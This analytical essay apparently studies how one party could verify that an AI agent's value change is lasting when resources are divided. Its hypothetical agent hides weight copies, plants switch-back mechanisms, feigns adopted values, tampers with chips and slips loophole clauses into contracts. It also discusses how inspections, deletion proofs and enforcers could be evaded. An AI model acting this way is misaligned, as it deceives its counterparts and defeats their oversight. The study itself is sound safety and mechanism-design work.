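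*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) describes how a client with only an ordinary computer can store data in quantum form on someone else's quantum server. Anyone can check the proof of deletion, and the client can also retrieve the data and delete it from the server in one step. However, the server can keep a record of the ordinary messages it exchanged with the client. Those messages determine the quantum state, so someone with unlimited computing power could probably recover the data after its deletion. This weakness would matter to B if A's original values had to stay lost for millions of years, and Chung and colleagues' method avoids it.

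Goyal and Raizes's proofs of no intrusion let a client with an ordinary computer test whether anyone has stolen its data from a quantum server, and the server can still use the data afterwards. In their scheme for encrypted data, only the person who encrypted it can run the test. *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing It* (2026) removes this restriction, and *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (2026) extends such tests to decryption keys. If A kept a quantum backup so that it could repair a faulty modification, B could use such a test to check that nobody else had a usable copy.

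### Why this doesn't work for ordinary weights

These methods work only if the information has been in quantum form from the start. Suppose A's owner takes an ordinary file of A's original weights, encrypts it in quantum form, and proves that it has deleted the encrypted version. The proof is valid, but the owner may still have the ordinary file. Today's AI models are ordinary files that their developers have probably copied many times, so certified deletion can't show that their old weights are gone.

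*Publicly-Verifiable Deletion via Target-Collapsing Functions* (2023) describes secure software leasing, an idea by Ananth and La Placa in which a user receives a program in quantum form and later returns it for verification. If A were a future agent whose original values had only ever existed in such a program, A's owner might be able to give them up in a way that B could check.

The owner would also have to run A without making an ordinary copy. Bartusek and Khurana show how a server can compute on encrypted data and then prove that it has deleted the data, but only if the server behaves honestly during the computation, and B has little reason to assume that A's owner would. Whoever wrote the original program would also know what it contained, so B would have to trust them or watch them write it. For an agent as large as A, all this would require far more capable quantum computers than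 current ones.

Even if every copy of the original weights were gone, someone might be able to reconstruct them from later versions of A.

### Copies at many sites

The more sites A has run at, the more reliable the test at each site has to be. Suppose A has run at 1,000 sites, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of holding a copy that the test misses. The chance that at least one copy survives is then 63 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, B would need a test that lowers the chance of a missed copy at each site to about one in 100,000.

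If B tests the sites one after another, it can miss a copy that moves from an untested site to one already tested. Testing all the sites at the same moment would solve this on a single planet, but not across astronomical distances. Suppose two sites are 100 light-years apart, and one sends A's original weights to the other by radio, then deletes its own copy. Fifty years later, verifiers test both sites and find nothing, because the only copy is in a radio signal that won't arrive for another 50 years.

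To catch any such signal, the verifiers would have to watch both sites for another 100 years. In a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, they might have to watch for 100,000 years, or longer if a slow spacecraft could be carrying a disk. B would do far better to insist on erasure before A's machines spread out and the parties divide the resources, although tests at home still couldn't detect a copy that A had already sent away.

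### A declared list of machines

B might settle for proof of a weaker claim, that A's owner has erased every copy on a declared list of machines. Existing methods could prove this if B knew how much memory each machine had, could place a trusted verifier next to it, and could stop other machines from helping it. The list would have to include backup disks and other storage as well as the computers that ran A.

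B would also want evidence that the list was complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors count the chips in a data centre, check their serial numbers, and compare the centre's power use with what those chips should need. For example, 10,000 chips that use one kilowatt each should draw 10 megawatts. If the centre draws 10.5 megawatts, it may contain 500 undeclared chips.

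These checks provide no evidence about data centres unknown to the inspectors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation in its proposal for verifying what AI chips have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, and inspections of suspicious sites to find hidden data centres.

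A stored copy is much harder to find than a hidden data centre. A hundred gigabytes fits on a memory card, which uses no power in a drawer and doesn't show up on a satellite image. B might learn more from any of the owner's staff who know about a secret backup, or from complete records of who has had access to A's weights. Searching for hidden data centres could still help, because a copy needs a computer to run on before it can try to take over A's share.

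Suppose B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an old copy remains on a listed machine and, independently, a 20 per cent chance that one exists elsewhere. The chance that at least one copy exists is then 52 per cent, and erasing the listed machines reduces it to 20 per cent. If any surviving copy would lead to a reversal, the erasure raises the joint projects' expected value to B from about 0.66 to 0.83.

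But an owner who plans to use an old copy will keep it off the list. If B suspects such a plan, it should assume that most of the risk comes from unlisted machines, so erasing the listed ones will reassure it very little. The proof is more useful if the owner made the list honestly, because erasing the machines then removes forgotten backups and leaves the owner with nothing to restore if it later changes its mind.

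## Replacing the agent with a verified successor

Much of B's difficulty comes from what A may have already done, such as hiding something in its own code before B first inspected it or leaving a copy on a machine that nobody listed. B could avoid some of this difficulty if A's share went to a new agent instead. In joint construction, the parties build that agent together, each watching the other, and then transfer the resources to it.

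### Merging two agents into one

In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs with cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company still has to supervise people whose interests differ from the owners'. Two AIs could also avoid the need for this supervision by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and property.

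The original AIs would need to verify the new one only while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. An existing AI may control the machine an inspector wants to examine, so it could display one program while running another. The builders of a new AI can check each part as they add it, and the AI controls nothing until they switch it on.

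If w is the weight on A's utility function, the successor maximises

wU(A) + (1 − w)U(B).

In the earlier example of near and far galaxies, A values them at 60 and 40 points, and B at 40 and 60. With equal weights, the successor uses the near galaxies as A would and the far ones as B would, so each party gets 60 points. But if w is 0.61, using the far galaxies as A would counts for 24.4 (0.61 × 40), and using them as B would counts for 23.4 (0.39 × 60), so the successor uses all the galaxies as A would and B gets nothing.

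In later forum discussions, one participant suggested bargaining over the probabilities of different weights and then drawing the weights at random, which gives a compromise only on average. Another pointed out that if one utility function turns out to be much easier to satisfy, the successor may ignore the other completely. B could avoid both problems by insisting that the builders write the division of resources into the successor, so that it must use the far galaxies as B would, whatever it later discovers.

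Dai didn't discuss agents that change their values to win a larger share, so applying his proposal to A is an inference. The successor acts on whatever values its builders give it, so A can't win its share with one set of values and have the successor use it according to another. If A falsely claimed to want the joint projects, the successor would still carry them out. A would still accept the joint projects, because they serve its original values better than no deal would, but it would have no reason to accept a successor that served those values worse.

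### Building, transferring and shutting down

In the later discussions, Dai and others worked out a procedure based on Tim Freeman's idea for proving what code an AI runs. In Freeman's version, the AI lets a new machine replace it after both sides have watched it being built. Dai extended this to two AIs, A and B, that share one successor. A proposes a decision procedure for the successor, B makes a counter-proposal, and they continue until they agree. They then build the successor together, each checking that it runs the agreed program, before transferring their resources to it and shutting down. Dai stressed that the method enforces an agreement but doesn't help the parties reach one.

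Without a safeguard, whichever agent transfers its resources first could lose everything. Dai's safeguard is to program the successor to act exactly as A would have if only A has transferred its resources, and exactly as B would have if only B has. The successor carries out the joint plan only when both have transferred, so neither loses by going first.

The safeguard also creates a new risk for B, because the successor contains instructions to act as A would until the transfer is complete. If A could convince the successor that B had held something back, it might go on serving A with all the resources it had received. The builders should define exactly what counts as a transfer, and the successor should delete both sets of fallback instructions once it has received everything.

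One participant proposed transferring the resources gradually and visibly. Another replied that a method with no risk of loss would work just as well for transferring everything at once, and that some things, such as privileges and obligations to outsiders, can't be split.

A division by values allows a simpler order, in which the parties build A's successor first and give A's share directly to it. A would never control the share, so it could withhold only what it already owned.

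### The request for a formal example

A participant in the discussions asked Dai for a rigorous model, with two small programs that someone could write in Python. Dai answered with a game in which each player submits a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each different program it receives. Each player can then transfer its resources to its machine, which makes all that player's moves from then on.

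Suppose the players face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Both players submit a program that cooperates if everyone has transferred their resources to the machine and otherwise defects. If both transfer, each gets 3. If only A transfers, the machine defects on A's behalf and B gets at most 2, so B does better by transferring too.

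Other participants then worked out the mathematics and concluded that joint construction can support any outcome, including an agreed lottery, that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 2 by defecting, so the players could agree to toss a coin for who gets 4 and who gets 1, which is worth 2.5 to each on average. The participants also concluded that agents able to read each other's code can reach the same outcomes, as Dai had conjectured.

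This is only a partial answer to the request. The game assumes a service that always builds exactly the program it receives, but B has to make sure this happens when A is one of the builders. *AI cooperation in practice* discusses short programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other, but those programs start with each other's true code. Neither example models two suspicious parties checking each other's work.

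### Rebuilding each agent separately

Instead of merging, A and B could each let a separate successor replace it after the other had watched that successor being built. One participant argued that this is equivalent to merging in every way.

If both agents make concessions, one still has to go first. The same participant compared this to two people on the telephone who agree to hang up on the count of three. He proposed making each new agent almost identical to the old one, adding only the ability to make promises it can't break and to recognise other agents with that ability. The first agent to be replaced would then lose little if the other backed out, and once both were ready they could bind themselves to anything else. Dai preferred to think about a merger, because separate successors also have to recognise each other and stay coordinated at a distance.

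If A is the only one changing its values, only A needs a successor. To protect A, the builders could make the adopted values take effect only when the successor receives the larger share. If B backed out, the successor would keep A's original values.

Agents whose values are spread through a neural network may be unable to use either method. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* objects that AIs without explicit utility functions may be no better than humans at merging utility functions. Reading each other's code to cooperate might be like humans reading each other's brain scans. Dai has suggested that AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode what they value and optimise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He would expect AIs that could do this to outcompete any that couldn't.

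Training a successor from scratch would help B somewhat. B could check the program and the training data, then repeat the training to confirm that it produces the same weights. That would rule out a secret addition to the weights, but B would still have to find out what values the training had produced.

### Reversals that remain possible

Joint construction protects well against anything A hid inside itself, because the successor doesn't inherit A's old machine or code. It also makes A's snapshots less dangerous, provided the successor generates its own secret keys.

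A might still keep some of its existing property. In the joint-projects example, each unit that A hid and spent on its original aims would be worth only 0.1 more by its original values than a unit spent on the projects, but B would lose 0.9. A would be more tempted to hide property if the adopted values served its original ones less well.

B can watch the original A shut down, but a copy of A might survive elsewhere. If A had held back some property, the copy could offer it to the successor in return for changing its values.

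A could also tamper with the factory, the chips or the equipment that the successor will later use in its galaxies. One participant in the forum discussions suggested a "split and choose" test of whether the parties had installed the agent they designed. For example, they could build ten machines from the same design, and B could pick one to use and take the other nine apart. If A had tampered with one machine, B would have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. The test wouldn't reveal a flaw in the design, since all ten machines would share it.

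Whoever owns the successor's machines must also give up the power to alter it. This may conflict with AI safety. Dai has argued that an AI that lets humans shut it down or correct it probably could not merge with one that doesn't.

In 2008, Dai also considered groups of minds that modify themselves to share one utility function, with a trusted third party to check that everyone complies. He expected such groups to keep merging until two were left, and asked who would then act as the third party. Joint construction is a partial answer, because each group can watch the other. But if B said that A had altered a chip and A denied it, no neutral party could settle the dispute. Before the transfer, such a dispute would only end the deal, but afterwards it could start a conflict.

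Another participant proposed using ordinary hardware as a neutral party. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds to run on a certain chip, and the fastest known simulation of that chip would take 20. If A runs the program and the right answer arrives after 10.5 seconds, the program probably ran on a real chip rather than in a simulation that A controls. It could then set up a secure link with B and act as a referee. The scheme fails if A has secretly altered the chip or has a faster simulator than B knows about.

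### Successors with surrogate goals

An agent may also change its successor's values to make threats less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent run his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking it unless the agent withdraws from the local market. To protect himself, Bob makes the agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob is unharmed.

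For this to work, Alice must believe the agent really cares about the burning. The researchers tested several ways of giving language models such a goal, using 101 invented threats and older models such as GPT-4. Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best at making a model respond to threats to burn money as it would to ordinary threats. A three-step method did almost as well, with fewer side effects. The model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version.

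The three-step method can leave the model's weights unchanged. This helps Alice because the surrounding code is probably easier to inspect than the model's values, but it also lets Bob remove the surrogate goal by deleting the first two steps.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, also count changes that leave everyone as well off as before. They study players who send representatives to play for them, as in strategic delegation. A new set of instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if the players can be certain, without estimating how the representatives will play, that each of them will do at least as well as with the original instructions.

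In their main example, two countries want the same desert, and each sends a representative who may demand it or give way. By default, the representatives bring armies, and war follows if both demand the desert. The countries can instead tell them to bring no armies but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war:

| What the representatives do | Worth to each country with armies | What the new instructions tell them to assume | Worth to each country without armies |
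|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 and −3 | −3 and −3 | 1 and 1 |
| One demands | 2 for it, 0 for the other | 2 for it, 0 for the other | 2 for it, 0 for the other |
| Neither demands | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If each demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetrical equilibrium, the chance of a clash is 1/16, and the new instructions raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that the change can't hurt them even without knowing these chances.

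The argument makes two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't affect their play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must make its instructions depend on the other's. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed opponent. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that under mild conditions, the players can reach any safe Pareto improvement in an equilibrium with such instructions.

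They assume that the instructions are binding and that both sides can see them. Their result shows what players could do with a credible commitment, but not how to make one. In some games, only one player needs to be able to commit. Joint construction might make this possible if the other side could watch the representative being built and be sure that nobody could change it afterwards.

### Objections to surrogate goals

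A critic on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected that people may bargain harder once they know that conflict has become less harmful. In the critic's example, bandits demand goods from a caravan, which promises to treat unarmed demands exactly like armed ones. The merchant who owns the caravan can tell it in advance to give in or resist:

| | Armed demand | Unarmed demand |
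|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3 for the caravan, 3 for the bandits | 4 for the caravan, 4 for the bandits |
| Caravan resists | −2 for both | 9 for the caravan, −1 for the bandits |

If the caravan would have given in to armed bandits, the promise to treat armed and unarmed demands alike seems to raise each side's payoff from 3 to 4. But once the bandits come unarmed, the merchant does better by telling the caravan to resist. The caravan still treats both kinds of demand alike, yet the bandits get −1 instead of the 3 they would have got with weapons.

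A commenter replied that the caravan should promise to respond as it would have if only armed demands were possible. The critic agreed that this would be a different commitment but doubted that people could make it, because it is hard to know what they would have done in a world without surrogate goals. The critic thought advanced AI systems might be able to. In another reply, two clients contract to pay their lawyers according to the modified payoffs. The lawyers then have reason to ignore private pleas to be tougher, though the clients might hire more aggressive lawyers in the first place.

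The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda discusses this problem and two conditions that counterparts might impose. Participation independence requires an agent to demand the same amount whether or not the other side joins in the safe Pareto improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to demand what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that always demands 60 per cent, but would have demanded 50 per cent with that knowledge, meets the first condition and fails the second. The Center hasn't settled whether the second is necessary.

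If it is, the timing of the surrogate goal may matter. An agent that adopts the goal before choosing its demands stands to lose if the other side carries out a threat against that goal, so it has less reason to demand more. The agenda also warns that developers might accidentally rule out surrogate goals, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval, with no exception for when it can't reach any humans.

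The Center asks whether an agent could reassure others by giving its AI a surrogate goal and leaving all decisions to the AI, since others could then simply verify the change. They would also need to know how long the AI would keep that goal.

### If the agent drops the surrogate goal

None of these works gives a full account of temporary surrogate goals, so the following analysis is the author's inference and its numbers are invented. Suppose giving in would cost Bob $400 and bring Alice the same amount, the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, and the agent gives in to 70 per cent of threats. An ordinary threat then costs Bob $580 on average (0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 1,000). With a lasting surrogate goal, the average falls to $280, because the burning doesn't hurt him.

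Once Alice has committed to burning the money, however, Bob would like to remove the goal before the agent answers. The agent would then refuse, Alice would burn $100, and Bob would lose nothing. If Alice foresees this, she will threaten to run the advertisements instead, and Bob will lose the benefit of the surrogate goal.

Even a small doubt may change her choice. An ordinary threat is worth $250 to her on average (0.7 × 400 − 0.3 × 100). If there is a 5 per cent chance that Bob removes the goal in time, a threat to burn money is as attractive only if carrying it out would cost her no more than about $48. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests compensating threateners for such doubts by making the agent respond to a cheaper surrogate threat as it would to a more expensive ordinary one. With these numbers, this can't work if the chance of removal is above about 11 per cent, unless the agent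 also gives in more often.

A surrogate goal may need to last only as long as a confrontation, because Alice loses nothing if the agent drops the goal after it has answered and she has acted. But some demands take longer to meet. If Alice wants Bob's agent to stay out of the market for ten years, the goal has to last that long, or the agent will return as soon as it no longer minds her burning the money. An agent that drops the goal between threats must also be able to restore it credibly before the next one, or the next threatener will target what Bob really values.

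## Paying out so that reversal does not pay

B would not need evidence that A's new values will last if nobody could gain by restoring the original ones. The parties can try to arrange this through the way A receives its share, or by restricting what anyone who controls the share can do with it. The changed A should welcome such arrangements, which are meant to deter the original A from planting a switch-back mechanism and any owner or ally from restoring its values later.

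None of the works below discusses agents that change their values, so applying them to A is the author's inference. The calculations about A and B are the author's own.

### Instalments

In the joint-projects example, A receives 0.6 of the resources, and each unit it spends on the projects is worth 0.9 to its original values and 0.9 to B. Suppose a neutral party pays A in four instalments of 0.15. A spends each one when it arrives, and the neutral party checks A's values before paying the next. If A has changed back, the payments stop and neither side gets the rest.

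| What A does | Worth to A's original values | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its adopted values | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Changes back on receiving the third instalment | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Changes back on receiving the fourth | 0.555 | 0.805 |
| Saves all four, then changes back | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If A can't save, the best time to change back is just after the last payment. By then it has spent 0.45 on the joint projects, so it gains only 0.015 from the reversal instead of 0.06. With n equal instalments, the gain is 0.06/n, which never reaches zero. If A can save, instalments don't reduce the gain at all.

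*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Ledger Swaps with Packetized Payments* (2021) reaches a similar result for two traders who exchange digital assets in small alternating transfers. With N transfers, each trader risks 1/N of the total at a time, but a malicious trader never completes the exchange. So if 90 per cent of the traders on each side are honest, 19 per cent of exchanges remain unfinished.

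A's gain from changing back depends on the size of the last instalment, so making the payments shrink over time would reduce it. Suppose each of the first nine payments is half of what remains, and the tenth covers the rest. A then gains about 0.0001 by changing back, compared with 0.006 under ten equal payments. But A receives half its share at once, so B loses more if A's original values return early for some reason that payments can't influence.

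Frequent checks also have a drawback if they are sometimes wrong. Suppose each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly detecting a reversal and stopping the payments. With more than 16 equal instalments, an A that kept its adopted values would expect less than the 0.5 it gets without a deal.

The scheme would collapse if B made the payments itself and could stop at will. Keeping the last instalment is worth 0.15 to B, while A's spending it on joint projects is worth only 0.135, so B would keep it. If A expects no fourth instalment, it will change back on receiving the third, so B will keep the third as well, and so on back to the first. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson notes the same unravelling in Lester Telser's model, where the only penalty for breaking an agreement is that the other side stops dealing.

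*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) avoids a last payment by imagining three agents with infinitely many items to exchange. The agents take turns as the go-between for the other two, and they stop dealing with anyone who cheats. A's share is finite, so there will be a last payment, and A needs a payer that B can't stop.

### Claims that lapse

One answer to saving is to give A a claim that lapses if its values change back, so that it loses whatever it hasn't spent. Williamson's book describes a similar arrangement between companies and the shops that trade under their brands. The company may insist on owning the land and renting it to the shopkeeper on a short lease. A shopkeeper who lets quality slip can then lose both the lease and money spent on the site.

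If A saves its whole share of 0.6 and then changes back, it gains only if it can keep more than 0.54. A lapse that recovers just over a tenth of the savings is therefore enough to remove the gain.

If A's claim lapses before A has spent anything and its resources go to B, B ends up with everything, which is worth 1 to B, compared with 0.94 if A keeps its adopted values. B would then have reason to fake evidence of a reversal, or even to cause one.

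The parties could instead have a trustee spend the lapsed share on the joint projects. A's original values would get 0.54 and B would get 0.94 whether or not A changed back, so neither side would gain from a reversal. But if the parties could rely on a trustee to do this, they could give it the share from the start, much as they would with a jointly built successor.

### Deposits

A could also put up something of its own that it would lose by changing back. Economists call this a hostage, after the old practice of exchanging people to secure a treaty. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, argued that hostages can support ordinary trade.

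His book gives a simple model. A supplier must spend 10 on special equipment before a buyer knows whether it wants the product, which will then cost another 20 to make. The product may turn out to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer, with every amount equally likely. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge about 35.5 to break even. If the buyer forfeits 10 to the supplier on cancelling, the supplier can charge 30. The buyer then takes the product whenever it is worth more than the 20 it costs to make, as it would if the two were one firm. (The amounts are invented, but the formulas are Williamson's.)

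Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, applies the idea to trust. One person decides whether to trust another, who can then honour the trust or abuse it. A deposit makes trust safe if the second person would lose more by forfeiting it than he could gain by abusing the trust. Raub takes an extreme example from Schelling. A kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

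If A receives its whole share at once, it gains 0.06 by changing back, so its deposit must be worth more than 0.06 by its original values. The deposit's worth by A's adopted values matters much less, because the changed A doesn't need deterring.

In Raub's simple model, a trustworthy person would risk a deposit of any size, since he would be sure to get it back. Raub finds this implausible and describes an extended model in which things can go wrong by accident. A faces a similar risk if an inspector wrongly reports a reversal. Let D be the worth of the deposit, p the chance that the inspector detects a real reversal, and q the chance of a false report. The deposit deters A if

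(p − q)D > 0.06.

A must also prefer the deal to the 0.5 it gets without one, so qD must be below 0.04. Both conditions can hold only if p is more than 2.5 times q. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, any deposit between 0.15 and 0.4 works, but no deposit works if p falls to 0.2 and q stays the same. Combining the deposit with four instalments would reduce the required ratio of p to q to about 1.4, provided the checks between payments were free of errors.

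*Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) addresses the same problem in online trade. A seller decides whether to ship an item, the buyer decides whether to pay, and a smart contract can infer only with some probability whether the seller shipped it. The paper calculates payments that make honesty the better choice for both.

Whoever holds a deposit may want to keep it, and Williamson warns that the holder might provoke a breach or invoke a technicality to do so. He advises a king who loves two daughters equally to offer the ugly one as a hostage, since the other side will be less tempted to keep her. A should likewise choose something that its original values prize and B has no use for, such as a region rich in habitable planets but poor for computation. But such a deposit wouldn't compensate B if A did change back.

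The forfeit must also be credible, as a critical summary of Williamson's article points out, because A and B could renegotiate it like any other penalty. If a deposit of 0.07 is to be destroyed, A could offer B 0.02 of it in return for keeping the rest, and would still be better off. The forfeit therefore has to take effect without needing either party's consent.

### Distant galaxies

None of this works unless A uses its resources as they arrive or someone can recover them. Someone must also be able to detect a reversal and enforce the penalty. These conditions are hard to meet even on Earth. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) describes a trade in which buyer and seller both leave deposits with a smart contract, but only for digital goods that the buyer can check. According to the paper, if the buyer couldn't verify delivery, the problem would be much harder, and perhaps impossible,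 to solve without a trusted third party.

Galaxies are convenient units for dividing A's share. If the share were 1,000 equal galaxies and A received them one at a time, A could gain only 0.00006 by changing its values back at the end. But A would have to use up each galaxy before getting the next. At a million years per galaxy, this would take a billion years, and someone would have to guard the unused galaxies throughout.

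If the payer is 10 million light-years from A, 20 million years pass between a reversal and the arrival of an order to cut A off. The inspector and the enforcer would therefore have to be in A's galaxy, and the parties would have to build them before A left.

Enforcement may be the hardest condition to meet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when AI agents from different organisations meet with no common authority, no single organisation has the means to control them. Two agents in separate galaxies would be in a similar position, but would also lack the public infrastructure that agents on the internet share.

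A local enforcer might be too weak to seize anything from an agent A that controls a galaxy. It could instead issue permits that A's equipment needs to run and that expire unless the enforcer renews them. A would then gain nothing by destroying the enforcer. But A could use the permitted equipment to build machines that need no permit, unless the enforcer also controlled what A built.

The parties could also keep A's deposit near B. They would have to hold it until the last news of A's spending arrived, at least 10 million years after A had finished. This could deter A only if A, under its original values, cared about property so far away and so far in the future. Instalments and deposits seem much more promising for resources that A will use close to home.

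### Promises whose breach others can see

An agreement can also restrict A's actions without changing its values. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check afterwards from what happened. They argue that these are easier to enforce than a promise to act on an assigned utility function, which requires others to see how the agent makes its decisions. A court, or partners who care about reputation, can punish a forbidden act without knowing the motive.

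They look for promises that are safe Pareto improvements, like the instructions to the two countries' representatives. Their first type is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Alice, a contract lawyer, is negotiating with Bob, who isn't one. Because she could hide loopholes in the fine print, he insists on a simple contract, which is less useful to both. If she credibly promises not to use loopholes, he can accept a more flexible contract, and each gains 1 whatever they then demand.

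The second type uses a token game, which has no consequences except those the players have agreed to give it. Two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. They agree to write their choices on paper instead, and then to carry out whatever outcome they have assigned to each pair of choices:

| Choices | Worth to each country without the token game | Worth to each country with it |
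|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One sends its navy | 5 for it, 0 for the other | 5 for it, 2 for the other |
| Both send their navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Each new number is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries face a game with the same structure and should make the same choices. To produce the assigned outcomes, they draw lots among the actions they could take in the real dispute. For example, a two-thirds chance of (8, −1) and a one-third chance of (−1, 8) give an average of (5, 2).

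In the third type, players credibly reveal what they would have done and promise to do something else that depends on it. If all players can do this, they can find a safe improvement whenever the game might otherwise end in an outcome that they could improve for one player without harming any other.

Finding such promises can take a lot of computation. Deciding whether a game has any suitable disarmament is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. Deciding whether a suitable token game with drawn lots exists is much easier and takes only polynomial time. But in a two-player game, a token game that preserves the structure can't help if two of the likely outcomes have different payoffs and neither leaves room for improvement.

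Disarmament fits A best. A could keep its original values and promise not to spend its 0.6 on anything except the joint projects, which would give each side as much as a lasting change of values would. A rule that counts only values would still give A 0.5, so B would have to agree separately to give A the larger share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that someone will punish a breach, so B would still need an enforcer able to punish A.

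### Contracts that stop the act

Punishment after a breach comes too late if A has already spent everything. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes blocking the breach beforehand. An AI agent runs inside a program called the Airlock and can affect the world only through tools that the contract lists. Each time it asks to use one, it must supply a mathematical proof that the contract's clauses will hold throughout the operation. The Airlock refuses the request if the proof fails. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the Airlock can check it easily.

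In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee. After committing 900 euros to one hotel, the agent could prove that another booking capped at 1,000 euros would stay within the budget, but not one capped at 1,200.

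The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, then tries to send the passport in response to a fraudulent email. The Airlock blocks both requests without any information about why the agent made them. When the agent proves that the bookings are complete and the visa has been granted, the Airlock pays the agency, and the family can't withhold the money. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

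Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one. The proof assumes that the checker is sound, that the tool descriptions cover everything the tools might do, that the Airlock's records match the world, and that the agent can't act outside the Airlock.

For B, such a contract would cover every route to reversal at once. If the equipment in A's galaxies obeyed only an Airlock, the same clauses would bind a restored snapshot, an unchanged copy, and an A with a switch-back mechanism, so someone with A's original values would gain nothing by taking control. But A's owner might still break into the hardware, and it would be very hard to describe everything that galaxy-sized equipment might do.

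A contract of this kind can forbid A from spending on other aims, but it can't require A to care about anything or guarantee that A will make progress on the joint projects. In this example, A would still have some reason to carry out the projects if it had its original values, because the projects are worth 0.9 per unit by those values. If A had instead promised to pursue goals that were worthless by its original values, it might leave the galaxies idle. The contract could set a deadline after which A would lose the galaxies, but that couldn't make A work well before then.

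Some requirements are also hard to write as precise clauses. For these, the parties can appoint an expert, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdicts as true. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that someone might write a hotel's description to impress the expert without improving the hotel. Over millions of years, A would have many chances to learn how to satisfy a fixed expert without doing what B wanted.

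The proposal is also at an early stage. The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves the design of deposits and other remedies for later. It doesn't test whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough to be useful.

### When the contract did not foresee the situation

A contract can fail to give the parties what they wanted even when every term is met. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract for a family holiday that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't say that their dates must match. An agent that wanted the family to have a good holiday would notice the problem, but one that only had to satisfy the clauses might not bother.

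*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* argues that complex contracts always have gaps, because the parties can't foresee everything and often plan badly for what they do foresee. It quotes a 32-year coal supply contract in which the two companies acknowledge this. If unexpected events make the terms unfair, they must negotiate in good faith, and the dispute goes to arbitration if they can't agree within 60 days. A and B could include a similar clause, but an exchange of messages between their galaxies might take 20 million years.

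Values can guide an agent in situations that a contract doesn't cover. Suppose the contract tells A to build a certain kind of research station, and A later discovers a design that B would like twice as much. A will want to use the better design if it has kept its adopted values, but if it has only promised to follow the contract, it may keep building the old one. The contract may even forbid the change.

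Whether A's adopted values or the contract protects B better depends on how likely each is to fail. Let r again be the chance of reversal, and u the chance that an unforeseen situation makes the clauses useless to B, so that an A with its original values could spend everything on its original aims. If B relies only on A's adopted values, it can expect 0.94 − 0.54r, as before. If it relies only on the contract, it can expect 0.94 − 0.54u. With r at 0.2 and u at 0.3, these are about 0.83 and 0.78. If B has both and the failures are independent, it loses the joint projects only when both fail, and it can expect about 0.91.

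The failures might not be independent, because A helps to write the contract. If A plans to change back, it has reason to propose clauses with a gap that it has noticed and B hasn't. B should have the clauses checked for gaps before the division, and be suspicious of any clause that A is unusually keen to include.
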